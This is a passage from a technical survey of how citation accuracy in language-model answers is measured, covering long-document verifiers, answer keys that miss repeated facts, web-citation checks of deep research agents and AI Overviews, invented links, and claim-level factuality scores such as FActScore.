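Searching first helped the Llama models cite. On Natural Questions, cutting the input from about 35,000 tokens to 10,000 raised the 70B model's citation F1 from 25.1% to 51.6%, and the recall of its answers rose too, from 76.5% to 81.0%. On HotpotQA, its citation F1 rose from 54.9% to 62.2%, but answer recall fell from 85.4% to 81.1%. (The paper's text describes compression as harmful to citations on HotpotQA, but in its own figures this is true only of summarising the input.)

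This looks like the opposite of LAB's result, where cutting the document down did not help GPT-4 or Flan-T5-XL. The added text is a likely reason for the difference. Tang and colleagues lengthened their inputs with passages that share few names with the original document, so that the additions would not affect the right answer. A search program can easily discard such passages. The other pages of a real trial report are harder to discard because they mention the same drug and patients, and the model may need some of them to understand the passage it cites.

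### Where the evidence sits

Accuracy depends on where the evidence appears as well as on the length of the input. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) placed gold evidence at 11 different depths in inputs of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, filling the rest with text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. The five open models they tested were usually most accurate when the evidence came at the very start or end, and accuracy generally fell as the input grew.

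The effect varied enormously between models. On claims from the FEVEROUS dataset, half of them true to the evidence and half not, two of the models scored:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 62% | 64% |
| The claim and its evidence | 82% | 82% |
| The same, with the evidence in the middle of 16,000 tokens | 52% | 83% |

Qwen2.5 7B did worse with evidence buried in the middle of the input than with no evidence, and only slightly better than chance. Qwen3 32B's performance did not drop. Longer inputs are not always harder, since Qwen3 32B's lowest score with evidence in the middle, 76%, came from an input of only 4,000 tokens.

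Buchmann and colleagues had looked for the same weakness in the middle of LAB's documents and had not found it. On most datasets, the models cited passages from roughly the same parts of the document as the annotators did, though answers tended to get worse when the evidence came late in the document. They suggest that a coherent document is different from a set of separate texts, which a model may expect to be in order of relevance. If so, tests with llama articles are better evidence of how a model handles a list of search results than of how it reads a contract.

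*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) presents *FullCite*, a method that makes a model give both a document and an exact quotation for each claim. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with five documents each, 81.8% of the citations went to the first two documents. Experts had marked all five as relevant, so the first two may often be good sources, but the other three rarely got a citation.

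The researchers also found that models are better at choosing the right document than the right sentence. With a plain instruction to cite, Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 58.1% for documents on BioASQ and 6.2% for the quoted evidence. Part of the gap arose because models changed a few words when quoting, so the researchers added a step that replaces each near-quotation with the closest passage in the document. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the F1 for evidence rose from 12.8% to 61.9%. But the F1 for documents also rose, from 33.9% to 81.0%, which fixing quotations can't explain. The improved method also let the model try again after an invalid citation, and the model cited more often. Both models in the study were small, and for the other, Gemma 3 12B, the same step lowered the evidence score on BioASQ.

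The problem persists in larger and newer models. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested 20 image-reading models on 1,897 questions about PDFs averaging 40.6 pages. The models had to mark the exact region of the page that supports each answer, and they often gave the right answer but marked the wrong region. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) tested 46 models on natural documents of up to 256,000 tokens and found that most could not make good use of texts as long as their advertised limits.

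### Verifiers that read only the beginning

The verifier also has a limited context window. Companies that check answers in real time often use small, fast verifiers that can read only about 8,000 tokens. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) puts typical contracts at 15,000 to 30,000 tokens and clinical trial reports at 20,000 to 50,000, while regulatory filings can exceed 100,000. If a model writes that a contract allows termination with 30 days' notice, and the clause is on page 25, a small verifier may not read far enough to check the claim.

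Researchers built a verifier that can read 32,000 tokens and compared it with one that can read 8,000. They tested both on 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, after inserting unsupported text into half of the answers. The 8,000-token verifier had to truncate its input in 95% of cases and caught 6% of the unsupported text, while the 32,000-token verifier caught 55%.

The verifier in this test accepted almost every claim, which is surprising because a verifier that can't see the relevant clause should reject too many claims for lack of support. A cut-off document can evidently cause either error, and a user who sees "supported" can't tell that the verifier read only the first half.

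Benchmarks with short documents can't reveal this weakness. The longest document in RAGTruth, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, is 2,632 tokens. On RAGTruth, the shorter-context verifier was slightly better at spotting answers with unsupported text, with an F1 of 79.2% against 77.0%, so a developer relying on that dataset would choose that verifier even though it fails on contracts.

A longer window doesn't guarantee that a model will make good use of the text in it, either. The 32,000-token verifier still missed 45% of the unsupported text. In a separate test, the underlying model could reliably use a word from up to about 2,000 tokens earlier in the text, but struggled beyond 4,000. The unsupported text was artificial, so the figures may not apply to models' own mistakes.

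### Searching and reading compared

The most direct way to separate search errors from reading errors is to give the same verifier the gold passage, then retrieved passages, then the full text. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, did this with claims about papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. One part of their benchmark has 500 claims taken from the papers themselves, so the correct label is always "supported". The verifiers accepted the following shares:

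| Verifier | Gold paragraph | Ten retrieved passages | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.8% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.8% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 84.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.2% | 81.4% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6% | 86.0% | 75.3% |

Imperfect search lowered o4-mini's score by 8.4 points, while reading the whole paper lowered it by 12.2 points, even though the paper always contains the evidence. Searching also used fewer tokens, about 2,200 per claim compared with about 21,000. For claims like these, which repeat a specific fact from the paper, a search program helps even when the verifier could read the whole text.

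However, every claim in this test is supported, so it can't detect a verifier that accepts claims too readily. The researchers read 150 of the errors made with retrieved passages. In 55% of them, the verifier had the right passage but required some further detail, such as an exact figure. In 36%, the search had missed the right passage.

The pattern was different for claims from real peer reviews. On 300 hand-labelled claims, GPT-5-mini chose the right label out of four for 31.7% when given the whole paper and 29.7% with its best search method. The figures for o4-mini were 26.7% and 25.7%. Because giving the models the whole paper raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning limits their accuracy on this task.

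The labels may be part of the problem, though. Always answering "partially supported" would score 35.7% on these claims, and only one of the five verifiers beat that when given the whole paper. The researchers drew the claims from a set whose original labels depend on the authors' replies to the reviewer, which a verifier given only the paper doesn't have. A second set of labels, based on the paper alone, matched the first for just 175 of the 800 review claims.

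Those 175 claims are a fairer test of the conclusion. On them, o4-mini scored 53.6% with the whole paper and 51.4% with its best search method, and GPT-5-mini scored 51.3% and 50.9%. Providing the whole paper still barely improved accuracy, which remained low. These results support the researchers' view that many review claims are hard to judge even with all the evidence, though less strongly than the hand-labelled results do.

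Some claims have no single passage that confirms them. If a reviewer writes that a paper reports no ablation study (a test that removes parts of a method one at a time), the verifier has to read the whole paper to confirm that the study isn't there. Ten retrieved passages can disprove the claim if one of them describes such a study, but they can't confirm it, because the study could be elsewhere in the paper.

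### When a fact appears in several places

In *Peerify*, the section that the answer key marks as evidence was missing from the ten retrieved passages for nearly half of the 500 claims, yet o4-mini accepted 90.4% of them. Some of this may be leniency, but a paper can also report the same result in the abstract, a table and the conclusion, any of which can support the claim.

Many answer keys list only one of those places. Suppose the key for the Drug D report lists the table row on page 12, which gives the 12% fall for patients over 65. The abstract on page 1 gives the same result with the same age limit, so a model that cites page 1 is correct, but it scores zero on both precision and recall.

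Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in two benchmarks of long documents with charts and tables. They define a "strict copy" as another place that states the same fact with the same value. In one example, the question asks for the highest share of voters who had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer key marks a chart on page 7, but the same figure, 92%, also appears in the text on that page and in both a chart and a sentence on page 34.

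In MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the test questions had a strict copy outside the answer key, compared with 28.1% in MMDocRAG. The rate depends heavily on the type of document, at 54% for financial reports and 4% for tutorial slides. Claude, a language model, did the original annotation. Two people then rechecked 60 questions. They confirmed 28 of the 30 that Claude had marked as having copies, but found copies in 4 of the 30 it had marked as having none. The true rates are probably closer to a third.

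The remedy is to score against a set of places for each fact. For a fact *u*, let

E(u) = the marked places that state *u*, plus all strict copies

A citation is correct if it belongs to the set for any fact the answer needs. A marked passage counts as found if the model cites it or cites copies of all its facts. In the Drug D example, E(u) contains pages 1 and 12, so the citation to page 1 gets full marks. Similarly, FEVER already let its annotators record alternative sets of evidence for a claim.

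Yuan and colleagues rescored published results with these sets:

- **Search.** On the 46 questions with a copy on another page, the share for which the top-ranked page had the evidence rose by 13 to 24 points. Over all 208 questions the rise was only 3 to 5 points, less than the 5 to 10 points lost because the key gave the wrong page.
- **Citations.** Among the 65 better systems on MMDocRAG, 11.4% of the pairwise rankings reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B rose from 20th to 4th.

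The old scoring favoured systems that cite many passages, because they were more likely to include the marked one. The fine-tuned Qwen models cited about two passages per question, while some of the systems that fell under the new scoring cited about five. GPT-4.1 ranked first under both methods, so the change matters more for comparing similar systems than for finding the best one.

Some of the results earlier in this section may have the same flaw, because LAB's evidence F1 and the quotation score in the *FullCite* study both compare a model's choices with marked passages. Clinical trial papers usually repeat their main result in the abstract, so GPT-4's post-hoc score on Evidence Inference could be low partly because the key left out correct paragraphs. Using a verifier to check the cited passage, as LAB's attributability score does, avoids this problem but introduces errors of its own.

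Repetition also affects benchmarks that use masking to build their answer keys. These benchmarks cover one part of a page at a time to see which part the model needs to answer correctly. If the fact also appears elsewhere, the model can still answer when the marked part is covered. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on questions whose marked evidence was repeated elsewhere. When they covered only the marked evidence, the model still correctly answered 94% of the questions it had previously gotten right. When they covered all the copies they had found, it correctly answered 53%. A test with a single mask would have wrongly suggested that many of those answers didn't depend on the document.

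Ma and colleagues used masking to build the key for *CiteVQA*. The benchmark's overall score also accepts other relevant regions, so a model that cites a copy doesn't necessarily lose marks. But masking may still affect which questions end up in a benchmark. DocAttriBench, which was also built with masking, takes some of its questions from MMLongBench-Doc. Of the 145 single-page MMLongBench-Doc questions that Yuan and colleagues had examined, DocAttriBench kept 68% of those without copies and 37% of those with copies.

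### Which real tasks come with one document

People often start with a known document. A lawyer asks whether a contract allows early termination, a reviewer checks a statement about a submitted paper, and an analyst looks up last year's net income in a company filing. A benchmark that supplies the document is realistic for these cases, and making the system search a large collection would add a difficulty that the user doesn't have.

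The documents in the benchmarks are often less realistic than the tasks. LAB's contracts average 1,697 words, much shorter than the typical length Liu, He and colleagues give. Inputs padded with unrelated text are long enough but lack the passages that are easily mistaken for the right evidence in real documents, such as a termination clause that applies only to one party or a table of results for a different age group. *Peerify*, *CiteVQA* and *LongBench Pro* use natural documents, so they better predict how a system will perform on a real paper or report.

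A single document is also not always enough, even when the task seems to supply only one. A contract may have a later amendment in a separate file, and a filing may correct figures from the year before. Checking a reviewer's claim that a method isn't new requires finding earlier papers, because the manuscript alone doesn't contain enough evidence.

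## Checking the web pages that a model cites

Search assistants and deep research agents, which run many web searches and then write a long report with citations, choose their own sources. After the model answers, the checker opens the cited pages and judges each claim using only those pages.

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Extract each claim from the answer, along with its link.
2. Fetch the linked page.
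3. Extract the page's text, ideally without menus and advertisements.
4. Ask a verifier whether the text supports the claim.
5. Average the verdicts.

Suppose a model's report states that Drug D cut hospital admissions by 12% and links to the trial report on a journal's website, but the trial found this reduction only in patients over 65. The claim should fail at step 4. A claim that the trial fully supports can also fail, for example if the journal blocks automated visitors or the checker extracts only the abstract. The final percentage of claims that pass doesn't show why the others failed.

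### From links to a score

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, set 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts pairs of statements and links from each report and removes pairs that repeat the same fact with the same link. A tool called Jina Reader retrieves the text of each page, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides whether it supports the statement. If a report on task *t* has Nₜ pairs, and the pages support Sₜ of them, then

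- accuracy on task *t* = Sₜ / Nₜ, or 0 if the report has no pairs
- citation accuracy = the average accuracy over all tasks
- effective citations = the average of Sₜ over all tasks

An agent's citation accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each task, so a report with two citations counts as much as one with 100. If both citations in the first report are good and 40 are good in the second, the agent's citation accuracy is 70%, the average of 100% and 40%, although only 42 of its 102 citations are good.

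In spring 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had a citation accuracy of 94.0% and 9.8 effective citations per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had an accuracy of 81.4% and 111.2 effective citations. Statements without a citation don't affect either measure once a report has at least one citation, so a model can score well on accuracy by citing a few safe facts and leaving the rest uncited. *ResearcherBench* (2025) deals with this by reporting both the share of cited claims that their sources support and how much of the report has citations.

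Du and colleagues also compared their judge with human annotators on 100 pairs. The judge agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts.

### Working links and relevant pages

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether each citation's link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the facts in the claim. They gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that browse the web.

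| Model | Reports with valid citations | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
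| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

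For the 11 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A user who clicked on a link to see whether the page looked reasonable would usually be reassured, even when the page didn't support the claim.

The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations, so their other scores come from few reports. Onweller and colleagues drew on 130 questions, but every success rate in the table is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that each model answered about 30. If so, Pixtral Large's other scores come from five reports.

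The researchers then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make before answering. The share of supported claims fell sharply:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

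At every limit, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has read many pages still finds relevant ones but struggles to describe each one accurately.

The fall is large but uneven. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls and another 20 between 100 and 150, with little change in between. Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed after 50. The paper doesn't report how many citations each percentage is based on, and the high starting percentages could be based on very few. For example, Claude's 80.0% could be 4 supported claims out of 5, and GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14.

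### How the scoring rules affect the result

Some of the unsupported claims may come from the way Onweller and colleagues match claims to links. When a citation appears at the end of a passage, their program applies it to all the preceding uncited sentences in that passage. Suppose a model writes:

> Drug D is a tablet. Doctors in ten countries prescribe it. Among patients over 65, it cut hospital admissions by 12% [link to the trial report].

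If the trial report supports only the last of the three claims, this passage scores one out of three. A program that checked the link only against its own sentence would score the passage one out of one and ignore the two uncited claims. Neither score is clearly right, because writers sometimes, but not always, use one citation for a whole passage.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a more selective rule. In one of its examples, a report cites a source for the efficiency of a new kind of solar cell, and the next sentence explains what caused "this improvement". That second sentence has no citation of its own but refers back to the first, so it inherits the first sentence's citation. A third sentence states that the panels can withstand hurricanes. Nothing earlier in the report gives a source for that claim, so *DEER* classifies it as unsourced rather than badly cited.

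Onweller and colleagues' rule could also explain part of the drop in score with more tool calls. If a model that searches more also writes longer passages between citations, the program will attach more sentences to each link. The score would then fall even if the model cited just as carefully as before. The researchers don't report the length of these passages, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop this explains.

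The relevance judge is also limited to the first 5,000 characters of each page, or about 800 words. That is usually enough to identify the topic. The paper mentions this limit only for the relevance test, but if the support test used the same shortened text, it would reject some claims that the full page supports.

The support test also gives a zero whether the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored 16.7%, but many of its failed claims may have been missing from the page, like most of the failures that Seo, Jeong and colleagues found in *Verified Misguidance*. Its score therefore doesn't show that the sources contradicted the other 83.3% of its claims, or that those claims were false.

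Finally, the program checks each link separately, whereas ALCE's citation recall combines the cited passages. A sentence that takes one fact from each of two pages and cites both therefore gets two zeros from the program. An agent that reads more pages may write more such sentences, which is another reason to be cautious about the fall in the table.

Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. I trust the broad finding, that relevant pages often lack the cited fact, more than any exact percentage.

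### Checking claims against every source

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, compare each statement with all the sources an answer lists, as well as the ones it cites for that statement. They build two tables with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation table *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 otherwise. In the support table *F*, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement. Then

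- citation accuracy = Σ(C × F) / ΣC
- citation thoroughness = Σ(C × F) / ΣF

where the multiplication is cell by cell. In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and there are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement. Citation accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. The support table also shows whether a badly cited statement has support elsewhere in the list, in which case the model found the right page but attached the wrong link.

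High thoroughness isn't always desirable, though. If five pages support the same fact, a writer who cites only the best one scores 1/5 for that fact.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public search assistants and deep research agents in August 2025. GPT-5's deep research mode had a citation accuracy of 79.1%, and Perplexity's had 58.0%. Perplexity's score is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that none of the listed sources supported 97.5% of its relevant statements, because a citation counts as accurate only if its source supports the statement. Both figures could be correct only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the automated judge considered irrelevant to the question. The judge's verdicts also had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on 100 cases, so the paper's definitions are probably more useful than its scores.

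SourceCheckup applies similar steps to medicine. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), a language model writes questions from medical texts, and the models under test answer in two or three sentences with a web address for every medical fact. A language model then splits each answer into facts to check against the sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, summarises the study as finding that working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model could search. The article adds that a source should also suit the user's purpose. For example, a page about a trial in adults could support a claim word for word but still be a poor basis for treating a child.

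### One in nine claims, or more than half of answers

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran the largest of these checks. AI Overviews are the machine-written summaries that appear above Google's search results. The researchers entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, collected 7,583 overviews and split them into individual claims. Grok 4.1 Fast then compared each claim with the text of all the pages cited in the same overview:

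| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims. The rate of unsupported claims had little to do with the credibility of the sources, so choosing more credible websites would probably not be enough to fix the problem.

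Oumi, an AI company, found that about half of AI Overviews contained facts that their sources did not support. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers that their sources did not fully support rose from 37% with Google's Gemini 2 model to 56% with Gemini 3.

Most of the difference comes from counting answers instead of claims. A typical overview in Xu and colleagues' data has 12 claims, and a single unsupported claim makes the whole overview count as unsupported. Every claim was supported in 41.9% of their overviews, so 58.1% had at least one unsupported claim. That is close to Oumi's 56%, although the two studies used different questions and Oumi's figure covers only correct answers.

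The studies in this section also differ in the text they give the verifier:

| Study | Text behind each verdict | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The linked page | 78% to 90% for four deep research agents |
| Onweller and colleagues | One linked page at a time, including links later in the passage | 39% to 77% for 11 proprietary models |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | One cited page at a time | 31% to 79% across search and research systems |
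| Xu and colleagues | All the pages the overview cites | 89% for AI Overviews |

Xu and colleagues count a claim as supported if any page linked in the overview supports it, even if the link is in the wrong place. Most of their searches were about popular topics such as sports and entertainment, while Du and colleagues set expert research tasks. The table therefore doesn't show that AI Overviews cite better than deep research agents. Scores can vary widely even for the same product. Perplexity's deep research mode scored 90.2% in Du and colleagues' test and 58.0% a few months later in *DeepTRACE*, which used different questions and a different judge.

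### Pages the checker can't read

The scores also depend on how pages that the checker can't read are counted. In *DeepTRACE*, Jina Reader returned an error for about 15% of the links because of paywalls or missing pages. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded these sources, reasoning that users probably couldn't read them either. Suppose an answer has 100 citations, the checker can read 85 of the pages, and 68 of those support their claims. The score is 80% if the unreadable pages are left out and 68% if they count as failures.

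Xu and colleagues kept only the visible part of paywalled pages, usually the headline and opening paragraphs, but fewer than 1% of the pages they collected were paywalled. They didn't collect pages from social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube, because these sites often require a login and block automated visitors. This left a bigger gap, since these sites made up 14.2% of the citations. If a claim really came from a YouTube video, the verifier would have marked the claim as unsupported.

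To see how much this could matter, they counted the unsupported claims in overviews that cited at least one such site. If the missing pages supported all of these claims, the overall rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. The true effect is probably smaller, because many of those overviews also cited ordinary pages, and some of the claims contradicted those pages.

Pages can also change between the answer and the check. In the "Climate" category, which included many weather searches, the verifier found support for only 48.2% of the claims. Google had shown current temperatures and forecasts, but the researchers sometimes fetched the pages hours or days later, after the numbers had changed. Claims about school closures had the same problem.

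Human checks of the verifier may not catch these errors. Two annotators reviewed 100 of its verdicts, and their final labels matched 98 of them. They used the references that the verifier had matched to each claim, so they couldn't find support on a page that the program had skipped. In a separate check of the first step, the program had extracted only 83% of the facts in a sample of overviews, so the rest never got a verdict.

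### Dead links and invented links

A link can fail because the page has disappeared or because the model made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates the two with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A program requests each page and, if the request fails, looks for an archived copy. The paper classifies the link as stale if there is a copy from any date, because the address once worked, and as invented if there is no copy.

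They applied this to ten systems' answers to the DeepResearch Bench tasks. Between 5% and 18% of the links failed, and between 3% and 13% had no archived copy. Five of the systems show how much the cause varies:

| System | Failed links | No archived copy | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
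| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's deep research agent had almost twice as many failed links as GPT-4.1 but probably invented fewer, since most of its failed links led to pages that once existed. Du and colleagues collected the answers in April and May 2025, so some of the pages may have disappeared after the agent cited them.

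The archive test can be wrong in both directions. The Wayback Machine hasn't saved every page, so a real page that it missed will look invented. It may also have saved an error page for an address that never had any content, which makes an invented link look stale. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds, but gaps in the archive push these rates up, so the true rates could be lower.

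Blocked requests are a larger problem for automated checks. In a second test, with questions from ExpertQA, between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's links returned error 403, which means the site refused access. Many of these sites were academic publishers. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these links in a real browser engine, 99.7% worked, so they don't count a 403 error as a failed link. They also made an exception for Reddit, which limits automated requests and accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations. Counting the Reddit links as failures would have raised that model's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

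These failures are fairly easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers, the share of failed links fell from 4.9–16.0% to below 1%. The tool couldn't determine whether another 10–20% of the links worked. It also tests only whether a link works, so a model could replace a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim.

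### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Many deep research systems use several agents, each a language model with its own job. A searcher collects and summarises pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator turns the notes into the final report. A bad citation in the report could come from any of these agents.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, find the source of an error by comparing each agent's output with the inputs it received. Suppose the researcher's notes state that hospital admissions fell by 12% among patients over 65, with a link to the trial. The orchestrator could make four kinds of mistake:

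- It drops the age limit, so its inputs no longer support the sentence. Hirsch and colleagues call this a hallucination.
- It repeats the result correctly but leaves out the link.
- It combines the result with a fact from another page and cites only one of the two.
- It uses a different note that has no link, even though it should rely only on cited information.

The trace starts with the agent that wrote the final report. If that agent's inputs don't support a sentence, the program attributes the error to that agent and stops. Otherwise, it moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting text and repeats the test, until it finds an error or reaches an original web page. If the researcher had already left the age limit out of its notes, the orchestrator would pass because it copied the notes accurately, and the program would attribute the error to the researcher.

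The program uses the pages stored in the system's log instead of fetching them again. This avoids paywalls and later changes to the pages, but it requires access to the log, which outsiders don't have for most commercial products.

Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. In Nvidia's AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of the final report's errors to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher. About 31% of all the errors were hallucinations, and the rest were problems with citations. Yet 70.8% of the researcher's sampled sentences contained mistakes, compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's. The researcher accounted for fewer of the report's errors partly because much of what it writes is left out of the report.

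The stopping rule also attributes more errors to the orchestrator. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the link, the trace stops at the missing link, before reaching the invention. The orchestrator's 84.7% share therefore counts only the last error in each trace, and fixing the orchestrator could expose earlier errors. When Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, its share of the errors fell to 77.0% and the researcher's rose to 23.0%.

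That instruction raised the share of sentences with adequate citations from 64.5% to 69.6%. Replacing the researcher's notes with extracts from the original pages raised it to 69.7%. Both gains are modest compared with the scores' standard errors of 3 to 4 points. On 50 sentences, the automated labels matched the final human labels only 76% of the time.

### How well people cite

People's citations also sometimes fail to support their claims. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, examined 1,485 Wikipedia biographies. They split sentences with accessible citations into smaller claims and looked for supporting evidence in the cited pages. In the main body of the articles, 26.5% of the claims lacked support.

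The quarter of Wikipedia claims counted as unsupported may include some that do have sources. The researchers left out print and paywalled sources, which many biographies rely on. If a sentence cites both a book and a news story, and only the book contains the fact, the claim counts as unsupported. Editors also often place one citation at the start of a paragraph or several at the end, so the source for a claim may be attached to a different sentence. The same habits make model-written reports harder to score.

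GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels. Three of the researchers first labelled 160 claims by hand to develop the instructions, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. That agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

Wikipedia's 26.5% is higher than the 11.0% for AI Overviews, but this doesn't show that Google's system cites better than people do. The overviews mostly answer popular searches, often citing recent news pages, while the biographies contain many details available only in books. A fair comparison would need people and models to write about the same subjects from the same accessible sources, and the same verifier to check both.

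## How open-domain checking finds evidence

An open-domain checker searches for its own evidence instead of opening the cited pages, so it can also check sentences that cite nothing. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepFact* that long research reports need this kind of check because many of their statements combine several documents and have no citation, and a cited source may be outdated or disputed.

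### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a model writes that Drug D is a tablet that went on sale in 2022, and adds: "It cut hospital admissions by 12%", with a link to the trial report. A typical open-domain checker has seven steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split | The answer | "Drug D is a tablet", "Drug D went on sale in 2022", "It cut hospital admissions by 12%" |
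| 2. Make each claim self-contained | "It cut hospital admissions by 12%" and the text around it | "Drug D cut hospital admissions by 12%" |
| 3. Write queries | The self-contained claim | "Drug D hospital admissions 12%" |
| 4. Retrieve | The query | Ten search results, with the news story at the top |
| 5. Select passages | The ten results | The few sentences closest to the claim |
| 6. Judge | The claim and those sentences | "Supported" |
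| 7. Combine | The verdicts on all three claims | 3 out of 3 supported |

Step 1 loses the original citation because the splitter passes on only the words of each claim. The search then finds the news story, which repeats the 12% without the age limit, and the verifier correctly labels the claim as supported by that story. No step opens the trial report, which doesn't support the claim. If the later review had come first in the search results, the verdict could have been "refuted", again without a check of the page the model cited.

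### FActScore

Three tools from 2023 and 2024 shaped this pipeline. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for biographies of 183 people. They split each biography into "atomic facts", which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checked these against English Wikipedia. The score is a precision:

- FActScore of an answer = small claims that Wikipedia supports / all small claims in the answer
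- FActScore of a model = the average over its answers, leaving out refusals

A biography with 40 small claims, 32 of them supported by Wikipedia, scores 32/40, or 0.80. A biography with only 10 claims, all supported, scores 1.00.

When people did the checking, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search assistant Perplexity 71.5%. Perplexity also cited web pages, but it did so about as often for sentences Wikipedia didn't support (37.6%) as for sentences Wikipedia supported (36.0%).

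The definition assumes that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The first and third assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies and Wikipedia. The second is harder to defend, since a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong cause of death. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes metrics that focus on errors in the important claims.

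Paying people to check one biography cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a model whether each fact is true or false. Its best variant for each system came within 2 points of the human score. However, a checker can rate a model accurately and still be unreliable on individual claims, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in an average. Even random verdicts would have given ChatGPT 50%, only 8.3 points from its human score.

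### SAFE and VeriScore

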